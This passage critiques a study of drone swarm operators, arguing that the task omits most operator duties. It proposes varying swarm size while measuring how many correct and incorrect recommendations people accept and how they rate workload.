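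The task also leaves out most of what a swarm operator does. Software can usually report a missing drone, as the researchers acknowledge, so an operator would spend more time assigning tasks and handling unusual problems. A more useful experiment would change the size of the swarm while people judged its recommendations, and count how many right and wrong recommendations they accepted after each change. Asking for a workload rating after only some of the changes would also make it harder for people to repeat their previous rating.
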